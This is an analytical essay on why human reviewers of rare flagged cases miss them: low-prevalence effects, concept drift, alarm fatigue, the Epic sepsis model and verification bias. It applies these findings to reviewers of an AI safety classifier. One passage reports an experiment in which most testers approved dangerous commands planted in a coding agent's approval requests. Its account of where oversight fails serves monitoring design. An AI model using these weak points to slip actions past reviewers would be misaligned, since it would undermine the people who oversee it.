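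Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. About 140 comparisons met their requirements, but fewer than half had usable data. When targets were rare, searchers raised their criterion for reporting one by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The true effect on the criterion is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, a common sign of publication bias.

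Besides adopting a higher criterion, searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner, so they may miss a target because they never look at it. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most of the low-prevalence misses to lapses of attention.

Most of the pooled experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of their low-prevalence trials, and few went below 1%. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* covers rarer targets, using data from millions of searches for illegal items in a computer game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items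 may also have been harder to recognise.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from people at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

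The comparison is imperfect because a false alarm in the laboratory sends nobody for more tests, which could lower the criterion at any prevalence. The four error rates also imply slightly less ability in the clinic (a $d'$ of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the laboratory), so the criterion may not account for all the extra misses.

Assuming bell curves of equal width, the same error rates give rough estimates of the likelihood ratio the radiologists required, about 1.2 in the clinic and 0.6 in the laboratory. If they had weighed misses against false alarms the same way in both places, the formula implies that the drop in prevalence from 50% to 1% should have raised the requirement 99-fold, but it only doubled. Either the radiologists cared much more about misses when the patients were real, or they adjusted far less to rarity than the formula recommends. The first explanation would mean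 they treated a miss as about 80 times as bad as a false alarm in the clinic, but less than twice as bad in the laboratory.

Reviewers can be right to use a higher criterion for rare events. Evans and colleagues think this is usually sensible (a light in the sky is probably not a flying saucer) but may be harmful in cancer screening. A higher criterion becomes an error when the reviewer's implicit cost ratio is lower than the one the designer intended.

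### Categories widen as examples become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found a shift in the opposite direction. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had not called blue at the start. Students for whom the share stayed at 50% showed no such shift.

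More complicated judgements shifted in the same way. Students judged 800 computer-generated faces, and as the share of threatening faces fell from 50% to 6%, they began to judge milder faces threatening. In another experiment, 84 students reviewed 240 research proposals as if they sat on an ethics committee. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to 4%, students rejected more of the borderline ones.

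Warning students that blue dots would become rarer did not stop them from calling more borderline dots blue as this happened. Levari and colleagues also asked some students to judge consistently, and gave others the same instruction plus the offer of a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. By the researchers' statistical measure, the shift was about 30% smaller with the instruction and bonus than with no instruction, but about a quarter larger with the instruction alone. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

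### Feedback can reverse the shift

Levari and Wolfe then worked together to find out why their results conflicted. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online with 60 people, analysing results from 51. Each person did the task twice, once being told after each answer whether it was right and once without this feedback. When the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people called fewer dots blue with feedback, as in visual search, and more dots blue without it. In a pilot, the effects were 1.2 standard deviations with feedback and 0.6 in the other direction without it. People's ability to tell the dots apart hardly changed in either condition.

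Lyu and colleagues suggest that people adjust their standards using whatever information they have. Without feedback, they know only how often they say yes. When targets become rare, they say yes less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and compensate by becoming more lenient. With feedback, they can see that most of their errors are false alarms, because most cases are now harmless, so they become stricter to avoid them.

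A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results with one exception. People who had just done the task with feedback did not widen the category when the feedback stopped, perhaps because they had learned how rare the targets were.

Later studies have confirmed the effect of feedback more consistently than the widening that occurs without feedback. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, asked 803 users of an image-labelling app to tell skin cancers from moles, with cancers in 50% or 20% of the images. Caruso and colleagues describe newer experiments on blood cells and road hazards, and Lyu and colleagues cite one on fingerprints.

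| Task | Participants | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | Online volunteers | Higher criterion | Lower criterion |
| Skin lesions | Online volunteers | Higher criterion | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Fingerprints | Examiners | Higher criterion | No change |
| Cancerous blood cells | Experts and novices | Higher criterion | No reliable change |
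| Road hazards | Volunteers | Higher criterion | No low-prevalence effect |

Some of these participants were professionals, but all were doing an experimental task. In the wider search literature, people without feedback still tend to raise their criterion for reporting rare targets, though by less than people who receive feedback. Prevalence-induced concept change may therefore matter mainly when people sort single, ambiguous items into a vaguely defined category.

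Judging whether a conversation is dangerous is often that kind of task. If an AI company moved from setting A to the more cautious setting B, the share of flagged conversations that are dangerous would fall from 0.9% to 0.05%. Reviewers who received no feedback might start confirming milder conversations as dangerous, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is. But both shares are far below any that Levari and colleagues tested, and reviewers who have only seen rare targets may have no earlier standard to drift from.

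Reviewers at work often get feedback on only one kind of error, because wrongly banned users can appeal but attackers whose conversations were cleared won't complain. If Lyu and colleagues are right about why feedback matters, hearing mainly about false alarms should raise reviewers' criterion for flagging. A company can't tell from theory alone which pressure will be stronger, so it has to measure its reviewers' criterion.

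Reviewers can also carry over a criterion from earlier work. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, people who had just judged a set with few cancers and full feedback required more evidence in the following set. Reviewers who move between queues may do the same.

### Labels that mix facts with costs

Instructions can also move the criterion. A team worried about misses may tell its labellers to flag a case "when in doubt". The labeller must then judge both how likely a case is to be harmful and how much doubt is enough to flag it, and the label records only the combined result.

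Suppose 1,000 conversations look much alike, and 200 of them are real attempts to plan an attack. Labellers told to choose the more likely answer will mark all 1,000 harmless, while labellers told to flag when in doubt will mark all 1,000 harmful. A model trained on the cautious labels will give such conversations a score near 1, although the true probability of an attack is 0.2, because it has learned to predict what labellers do under that instruction.

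This is harder to undo than the effect of a class weight, because a cautious label doesn't show whether the labeller was 99% or 20% sure. Collecting several labels per case recovers some of that information, since people disagree more about doubtful cases. A designer who treats the model's score as a plain probability and sets a low threshold will also count the cost of a miss twice. If the labellers' criterion drifted while they worked, the model will learn a mixture of standards.

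Labellers weigh the consequences of errors even when nobody mentions them. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. They collected 2,000 images or texts for each rule. Twenty people said which features each item had, without seeing the rule, and another 20 saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. In the first group, an item counted as a violation if the labeller marked any of the three features.

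The factual labels produced more violations under all four rules, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly for up to 38% of the items under a rule, and for up to 63% of the contentious items. Telling the first group the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

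Balagopalan and colleagues trained classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct judgements of violation. The classifiers trained on factual labels had more false positives and were less accurate. The loss in accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A wrong accusation might harm someone, whereas a wrong description of a picture harms nobody, so labellers may put more weight on avoiding false positives when they judge. The experiment gives stronger evidence of a gap between describing and judging than of this explanation for it. The participants were also online workers applying fictional rules with no real consequences.

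For a safeguard against cyberattacks, the factual question might be whether a message asks for working attack code, and the normative one whether it breaks the policy on cyberattacks. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend normative labels for systems meant to reproduce human judgements about rules, and doubt that such judgements can be cleanly separated into finding facts and applying a rule. But normative labels already reflect whatever error costs the labellers had in mind, which is a drawback when a designer wants to choose the cost ratio. Factual labels leave more of that choice to the designer, who then has to make it explicitly.

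Collecting both factual labels and judgements of violation would show how much they differ. The order of the questions may not matter much. Balagopalan and colleagues checked a subset of their items and found no significant difference between judgements of violation made before and after assessing the facts.

### Planted test cases

Airports can test screeners on rare threats with threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. Many countries require the system. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe it as a way to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats. They also warn that some projected threats look unrealistic, for example because of visual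 artefacts, which could make the system less effective.

A laboratory makes it easier to study whether planted cases help people find real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among these, each with a T and with feedback, which raised the overall share of targets to 25%. For the rest, they put the extra displays in a single block, half of them with a T. Both methods helped students find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, without noticeably increasing false alarms.

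When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting only one of the letters did not help them detect the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at items that resembled the letter the researchers planted most often. This search order was the main reason planted cases raised detection from 68% to 76% in that experiment. Students did not search more items or lower their criterion for identifying a target. A further experiment suggested that planted cases helped by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone could not explain the benefit.

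A company can plant copies of known attacks, but this may not make reviewers better at noticing new kinds, which is a serious limitation for rare catastrophes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only planting frequent targets in bursts, with feedback, improved detection, and this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not catch more cancers than having two people read each image.

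The case for planting is stronger when the aim is to measure reviewers. Evans et al. could estimate their colleagues' real miss rate because they knew which planted mammograms showed cancer, and they suggest making the method part of routine quality checks. They kept the planting rate low to avoid changing the behaviour they wanted to measure. Their estimate of 30% is based on only 50 cancers, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 44%.

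In the running example, adding 50 dangerous conversations a day to setting A's queue would raise their share from 0.9% to about 5.6% and add 100 minutes of reviewing. The higher share might change how reviewers work. An audit needs only one planted dangerous conversation a day. If reviewers caught every one for 300 days, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on their miss rate for such conversations. Planting harmless conversations too would let the company measure the false positive rate, and with both rates it could tell a change in criterion from a loss of ability. To test the classifier too, the company would have to plant the conversations before the classifier processes them.

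### Feedback and rewards

Feedback can make a reviewer's criterion more stable, but it doesn't make people better at telling cases apart. In two experiments with 518 adults, *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* found that feedback reduced bias but did not change ability. If harmful cases are rare, accurate feedback also teaches reviewers that the answer is nearly always no. *When experience does not promote expertise*, on security professionals who check for fake IDs, advises against using feedback to help people miss fewer rare targets. It also points out that security staff can't get feedback on every case in practice, because someone would already have to know the right answers, and then no screener would be needed.

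Planted cases have known correct answers, so reviewers can be given feedback on them, but nobody knows how well such partial feedback works. Some researchers have tried false feedback instead, telling people they had missed targets when there were none. Lyu and colleagues report that in one laboratory search task this improved detection but raised false alarms. They doubt it would work for long, because people stop trusting information they know to be unreliable.

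Rewards change the cost side of the formula more directly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people detect the rare ones. But when rewards favoured one target and prevalence favoured another, prevalence had the stronger effect. Telling reviewers that a miss would be disastrous may therefore offset only part of the effect of rarity.

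### Asking for a probability instead of a verdict

A reviewer who gives a probability leaves the judgement about costs to whoever sets the threshold, but the probability can still shift with the share of harmful cases. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research by Gur and colleagues in which the share of abnormal cases affected radiologists' confidence ratings but not their AUC. The radiologists used the scale differently but ranked cases about as well. A designer can correct for such a shift with a sample of known cases, whereas yes-or-no verdicts provide much less information for doing so. Some of the shift may be right, since an ambiguous case is less likely to be harmful when harmful cases are rarer.

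Asking reviewers for a probability can also change their verdicts. In a study of jurors by Simon and Mahan, described by Balagopalan and colleagues, people who first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act were less likely to vote guilty. A team that adds such a question to its review form can expect its new verdicts to differ from its old ones.

Another option is to ask reviewers to compare items. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned in a later study that also asked whether the chosen item was a target. Comparisons can therefore help rank cases, but someone still has to decide how highly a case must rank to warrant action.

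Reviewers would also need to be precise at the low end of the scale. If wrongly dismissing a flag is 100 times as bad as wrongly confirming one, reviewers should confirm any flag with more than about a 1% chance of harm, so they have to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. Few people can do that unaided. A scale with a few described levels is easier to use, and the team can match those levels to observed frequencies using planted and confirmed cases.

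## Alarm fatigue when most alarms are false

Even reviewers who apply exactly the criterion the designer wants can miss harmful cases by skipping flags or barely reading them. Long runs of false alarms seem to encourage both habits. Lowering the classifier's threshold produces more false alarms, so it can reduce the number of harmful cases that the classifier and its reviewers catch together.

### Overload, distrust and shallow checking

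Most of the research on alarm fatigue comes from hospitals, where the term has no agreed definition. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many described it loosely or not at all. Their working definition covers the cause (frequent alarms, or alarms that need no action), the resulting feelings of overload and strain, and the weaker response that follows.

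Alarm fatigue covers several problems with different remedies, and one of them is overload. At two minutes per flag, setting A in the running example gives reviewers about 34 hours of work a day, enough for just over four people. If the company switched to the more cautious setting B without hiring anyone, the same people would have about six seconds per flag. At that pace they would miss some true alarms even if they trusted the classifier completely.

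People can come to distrust alarms even when they have plenty of time to review them. They learn that an alarm is usually false and discount the next one, which Michels and colleagues call the "crying wolf" effect. Hiring more reviewers would relieve overload but not distrust, because each reviewer would still find that almost every alarm is false.

Shallow checking is the hardest effect of alarm fatigue to notice, because a reviewer can glance at every flag and close it, and the company's records will still show that the whole queue was reviewed.

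Research methods often don't distinguish these problems. Michels and colleagues found 27 ways of measuring alarm fatigue, 16 of which were questionnaires or scales. These record how staff feel, but not how many emergencies they miss. The results also conflict on basic points, such as whether experienced staff suffer more or less from alarm fatigue.

### Bedside monitors

An adult intensive care patient's devices sound about 820 alarms a day, or one every 105 seconds, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. Few need a response. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics* (2016) covers 24 observational studies, in which the share of alarms that needed attention or treatment ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. On one children's ward it was 1%. Many of the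 remaining alarms correctly reported a reading that didn't matter, so they were not false in the strict sense.

There is much less evidence that these alarms slow nurses down. Nine of the studies looked at responses, but only two related response time to the number of alarms. On an adult ward, nurses took 58 seconds to respond to the quarter of patients with the most alarms and 45 seconds to respond to the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no detectable difference, which suggests that nurses were slowed more by overload than by distrust of the alarms. In the other study, at a children's hospital, response times rose with the number of needless alarms in the previous two hours. Both studies were small and observational. Patients with many alarms may also need more care, which would keep their nurses busy for other reasons.

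Slow responses to alarms are not always dangerous. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia analysed video of 38 nurses caring for 100 patients, during which 11,745 alarms sounded and only 50 were critical. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that the nurses took more than ten minutes to respond to half of all alarms, but reached the critical ones in about a minute on average. Nurses who can tell which alarms are urgent are right to let the others wait. A reviewer of flagged conversations has less information, and may know only the classifier's score before opening one.

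Claims that alarm fatigue kills patients rest on weak evidence. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* cites US Food and Drug Administration figures of 237 deaths from neglected alarms between 2002 and 2004, and 73 alarm-related deaths in four months of 2010. These counts don't show how many of the patients would have lived if there had been fewer false alarms, since someone may have set the alarm wrongly or been busy with another patient. The 2016 review notes that the case for making alarms a national priority in US hospitals relied largely on anecdotes, incident databases and small studies.

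Reducing alarms can also do harm. In one randomised trial, lowering the blood oxygen level that triggers an alarm from 90% to 85% cut alarms by 61%, but real episodes of low oxygen lasting more than a minute were more common (6% compared with 2%). Another hospital had better results when it monitored every patient on a ward, using wide limits and short delays before an alarm sounded. The ward had only four alarms per patient per day, and emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges. The hospital changed several things at once, so the improvement may have come mainly from monitoring more patients.

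### Drug alerts and overrides

When a doctor prescribes a risky combination of drugs, hospital software shows an alert that the doctor can override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46% and 96%. Expert reviewers in these studies judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate, though often cited as evidence that alarm fatigue is widespread, does not necessarily mean that doctors are making mistakes.

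Doctors sometimes override an alert but still follow its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, where doctors overrode 92%. The most common reasons they gave were that they would follow the alert's recommendation to monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%). If they did, most of the overrides came from doctors who had read the alert and acted on it.

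Other overrides do put patients at risk. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers US primary care practices whose software had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and considered 32% of them inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of sharp falls in blood pressure or heart damage. The percentage might be lower for prescribers who override less.

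The source of false alarms matters as well as their number. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, a large teaching hospital's software produced 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions, and prescribers overrode 88% of them. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Half of all the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. Fixing that rule could have nearly halved the alerts without making the software less sensitive to any other interaction. An AI company could check whether one kind of harmless conversation causes most of its false flags before it raises the flagging threshold for all conversations.

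### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical records software, introduced a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of those stays.

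The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff had to evaluate eight patients to find one case. This low PPV is due partly to the rarity of sepsis and partly to the model's weak discrimination. It flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and about 17% of those without, a likelihood ratio of about 2, compared with 6.5 to 9.9 for the average suicide models.

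The alerts were even less useful to doctors, who had already recognised many of the cases. Only 183 of the 6,971 patients with an alert, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the problem to Epic's definition of the start of sepsis during development as the moment when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) adds that some of the model's input data, such as blood tests, may reflect a doctor's existing suspicion. An alert for a case the doctor already suspects raises the measured PPV but still takes up the doctor's time.

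Epic replied that Michigan had chosen a low threshold, which would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This can account for some of the false alarms, but not for the misses, because a low threshold should reduce those. It also can't explain the AUC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on the threshold. (Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.)

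*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. If a threshold produces more alerts than staff will tolerate, the hospital may turn them off, which reduces the model's sensitivity to zero.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the new version's PPV was 13% to 26%, roughly double the old version's 7% to 14%. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used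 the original.

Even with the better model, staff face many false alarms. How many depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for it to count as true:

| Sepsis begins within | Alerts per true alert |
|---|---|
| The rest of the hospital stay | 4 to 8 |
| 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| 4 hours | 24 to 69 |

A hospital that uses alerts to build a watchlist can work with the first row. If a nurse has to go to the bedside for every alert, the situation is closer to the other two rows.

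Hospitals often limit the burden of alerts by muting repeats for the same patient. Wong and colleagues found that muting for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a more serious problem at three hospitals near Boston. When they judged each prediction separately, muting reduced the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They think that early false alarms silenced later alerts just as sepsis was developing.

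These studies show how many false alarms staff had to deal with, but none measured how often clinicians ignored a correct alert. The effect of false alarms on staff is easier to study in the laboratory.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

For *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton sounded alarms while 138 students worked on a demanding task. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

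Matching, or answering the same fraction of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. When a quarter of alarms are true, that person should answer every alarm if ignoring a true one is more than three times as bad as answering a false one, and otherwise answer none. Someone who answers a quarter of them at random misses three quarters of the real emergencies.

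If reviewers in the running example matched the share of flags they opened to the PPV, they would open nine of the day's 1,009 flags under setting A and find a dangerous conversation about every 12 days. Under setting B, they would find one about every 200 days. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, where at least a quarter of the alarms were true and the students had another task to do. People whose whole job is to read flags will usually open them, but they may save effort by reading less carefully.

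Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the effects of false alarms and misses. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball in place with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

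| Alarm | True alarms accepted | Response time after a true alarm | Ability to detect failures ($d'$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 96% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| 32 false alarms | 93% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| 32 misses | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students whose alarm was sometimes false detected failures less well than students with no alarm, even though their alarm sounded for every failure. They rarely rejected a true alarm, but they took four times as long to respond as students with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. Checking was sensible because 44% of their alarms were false, but it was not very effective, since they still accepted 35% of the false ones.

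The students whose alarm gave false alarms also distrusted it when it was silent. It never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge whenever the alarm was quiet. But even then they controlled the joystick worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Dixon and Wickens had seen signs of the same pattern in an earlier drone-flying simulation, but had too little data to be sure. One possible reason is that people notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms reduce their overall trust more. The additional alarms may also have been distracting.

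The experiment suggests that false alarms do harm beyond the time people spend dismissing them. But with only about eight students per group and failures in half the trials, it is weak evidence of how large these effects are when failures are rare. It also doesn't show that a designer should prefer misses when a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm.

### The best threshold depends on the reviewer

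Designers usually set an alarm's threshold for the best balance of detection and false alarms from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, showed mathematically that this setting is not the best for the alarm and its human operator together. They modeled the alarm and operator as imperfect detectors whose evidence partly overlaps. The pair's performance was highly sensitive to how the operator's strategy interacted with the alarm's threshold, so they recommended considering the operator's workload when setting the threshold.

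The simplest case is a system in which a reviewer sees only flagged cases and the company acts only on those the reviewer confirms. If the classifier's sensitivity is $s$ and the reviewer recognises a share $h$ of the true flags, then

$$\text{system sensitivity}=s\times h.$$

Lowering the threshold raises $s$ but may lower $h$. The change helps only if $s$ rises by a larger factor than $h$ falls.

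Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the true flags under setting A and 70% under setting B. These figures are assumptions because nobody has measured recognition rates at such low PPVs.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| True flags that reviewers recognise (assumed) | 95% | 70% |
| System sensitivity | 86% | 69% |
| Dangerous conversations caught per day | 8.6 | 6.9 |

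On its own, classifier B misses a tenth as many dangerous conversations as A, but once the reviewers are included, it misses about twice as many. B was the better choice without reviewers at any cost ratio above about 21,000, but with them it is worse at every ratio because it produces both more misses and more false alarms. B loses its advantage as soon as the reviewers recognise fewer than about 86% of the true flags, so their performance doesn't have to fall to 70% for this to happen.

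Besides fatigue, recognition might be lower under B because the 0.9 dangerous conversations a day that only B flags have low scores, and may look harmless to a person too. This is the overlap in evidence that Sorkin and Woods included in their model. But these harder cases alone would not make B worse than A. If reviewers recognised 95% of the conversations that A also flags and only half of the extra ones, the system would still catch nine dangerous conversations a day. B does worse than A only if the many false flags make reviewers miss conversations they would have recognised under A.

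A company can measure recognition at each setting by planting known dangerous conversations in the queue. It would need about 35 planted conversations per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recognition from 95% to 70%, and about 180 to have the same chance of detecting a fall to the break-even point of 86%. The company would also have to run each setting long enough for fatigue to develop, and keep planted conversations rare enough not to raise the PPV noticeably.

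Alarm fatigue is not a concern when the system blocks flagged conversations automatically. If a person must review them, filtering the flags first is one way to keep a low threshold without sending reviewers every flag.

### Approving what AI agents do

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer, and it originally asked the user to approve each one. These requests were like alarms from a system that flags almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

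Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. As with drug overrides, that figure alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, built to replace the requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

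Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, though the low-prevalence effect could also contribute. But even fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue that built up during the session can't explain most of the failure. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or may never have read such requests closely. They also had less to lose than a real user, because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic published the results to support making the classifier the default, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

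In the experiment, the testers did worst on the dangerous commands that the classifier also got wrong. They refused six (5%) of the 116 that it allowed and 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked, although six cases are too few for a precise estimate. If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. If both had to object, they would have stopped 13%. In practice, people might look harder at a command that a classifier had already marked as dangerous.

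The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still lets through 11% of dangerous commands. Many users had already stopped approving each action. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Almost all of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.

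People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of the plan rejections must be about preferences and not danger. Still, plans come up less often than commands and give the user more to judge, so asking about plans may be a better use of the user's limited attention.

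## How reviewed flags become the next training labels

A reviewer's verdict on whether a flagged case is harmful often becomes a training label for the next version of the classifier. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a content moderation system that starts from cases labelled by 20 senior moderators. The system logs the cases it handles, moderators audit a sample, and the cases they admit become precedents for later decisions. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025) describes a Telegram monitoring tool in which users correct the classifier's labels as they search. The developers use these corrections to improve and test the classifier.

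Reusing verdicts is cheap, but reviewers can correct only the cases they see. If they see only flags, they never find a miss.

### What the records show

Suppose the company in the running example uses setting A, and its reviewers read every flag and make no mistakes. The company counts every unflagged conversation as harmless. After one day, its records compare with the truth as follows.

| | Company's records | Truth |
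|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations caught | 9 | 9 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| PPV | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Only the miss count and the sensitivity are wrong, but the sensitivity would be recorded as 100% however bad the classifier was. If it had caught one dangerous conversation and missed nine, the records would still show no misses.

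Checking precision (PPV) won't uncover the problem. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model's labels for whether job postings offer remote work, and notes that researchers who validate such labels usually report only precision. The labels passed that check, but in some groups, up to 26% of the postings not labeled remote did offer remote work.

The records also distort the choice of the next version. Suppose a new classifier catches all ten dangerous conversations. The tenth will look like a false alarm, because the records list it as harmless. If the company tests only on reviewed conversations, the tenth won't be in the test. Either way, no new version can beat the old one's recorded sensitivity of 100%, and a version that misses one conversation the old one caught but catches two it missed will look worse. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the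 decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general problem that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process the system is meant to improve.

Missed conversations also harm training. In a month, the company labels about 270 dangerous conversations correctly and marks another 30 as harmless. The classifier already misses conversations like those 30, so training on the wrong labels teaches the next version to keep missing them. Leaving out all unflagged conversations would avoid these wrong labels, but the next version would then learn only from conversations that looked suspicious, and its scores for ordinary traffic could be unreliable.

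### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often order a biopsy or other definitive test only for patients whose screening test was positive. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that this makes the screening test's sensitivity look too high and its specificity too low. Positive predictive value (PPV) remains unbiased if the decision to check depends only on the screening result, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, 26% of which had verification bias that the researchers had not recognised.

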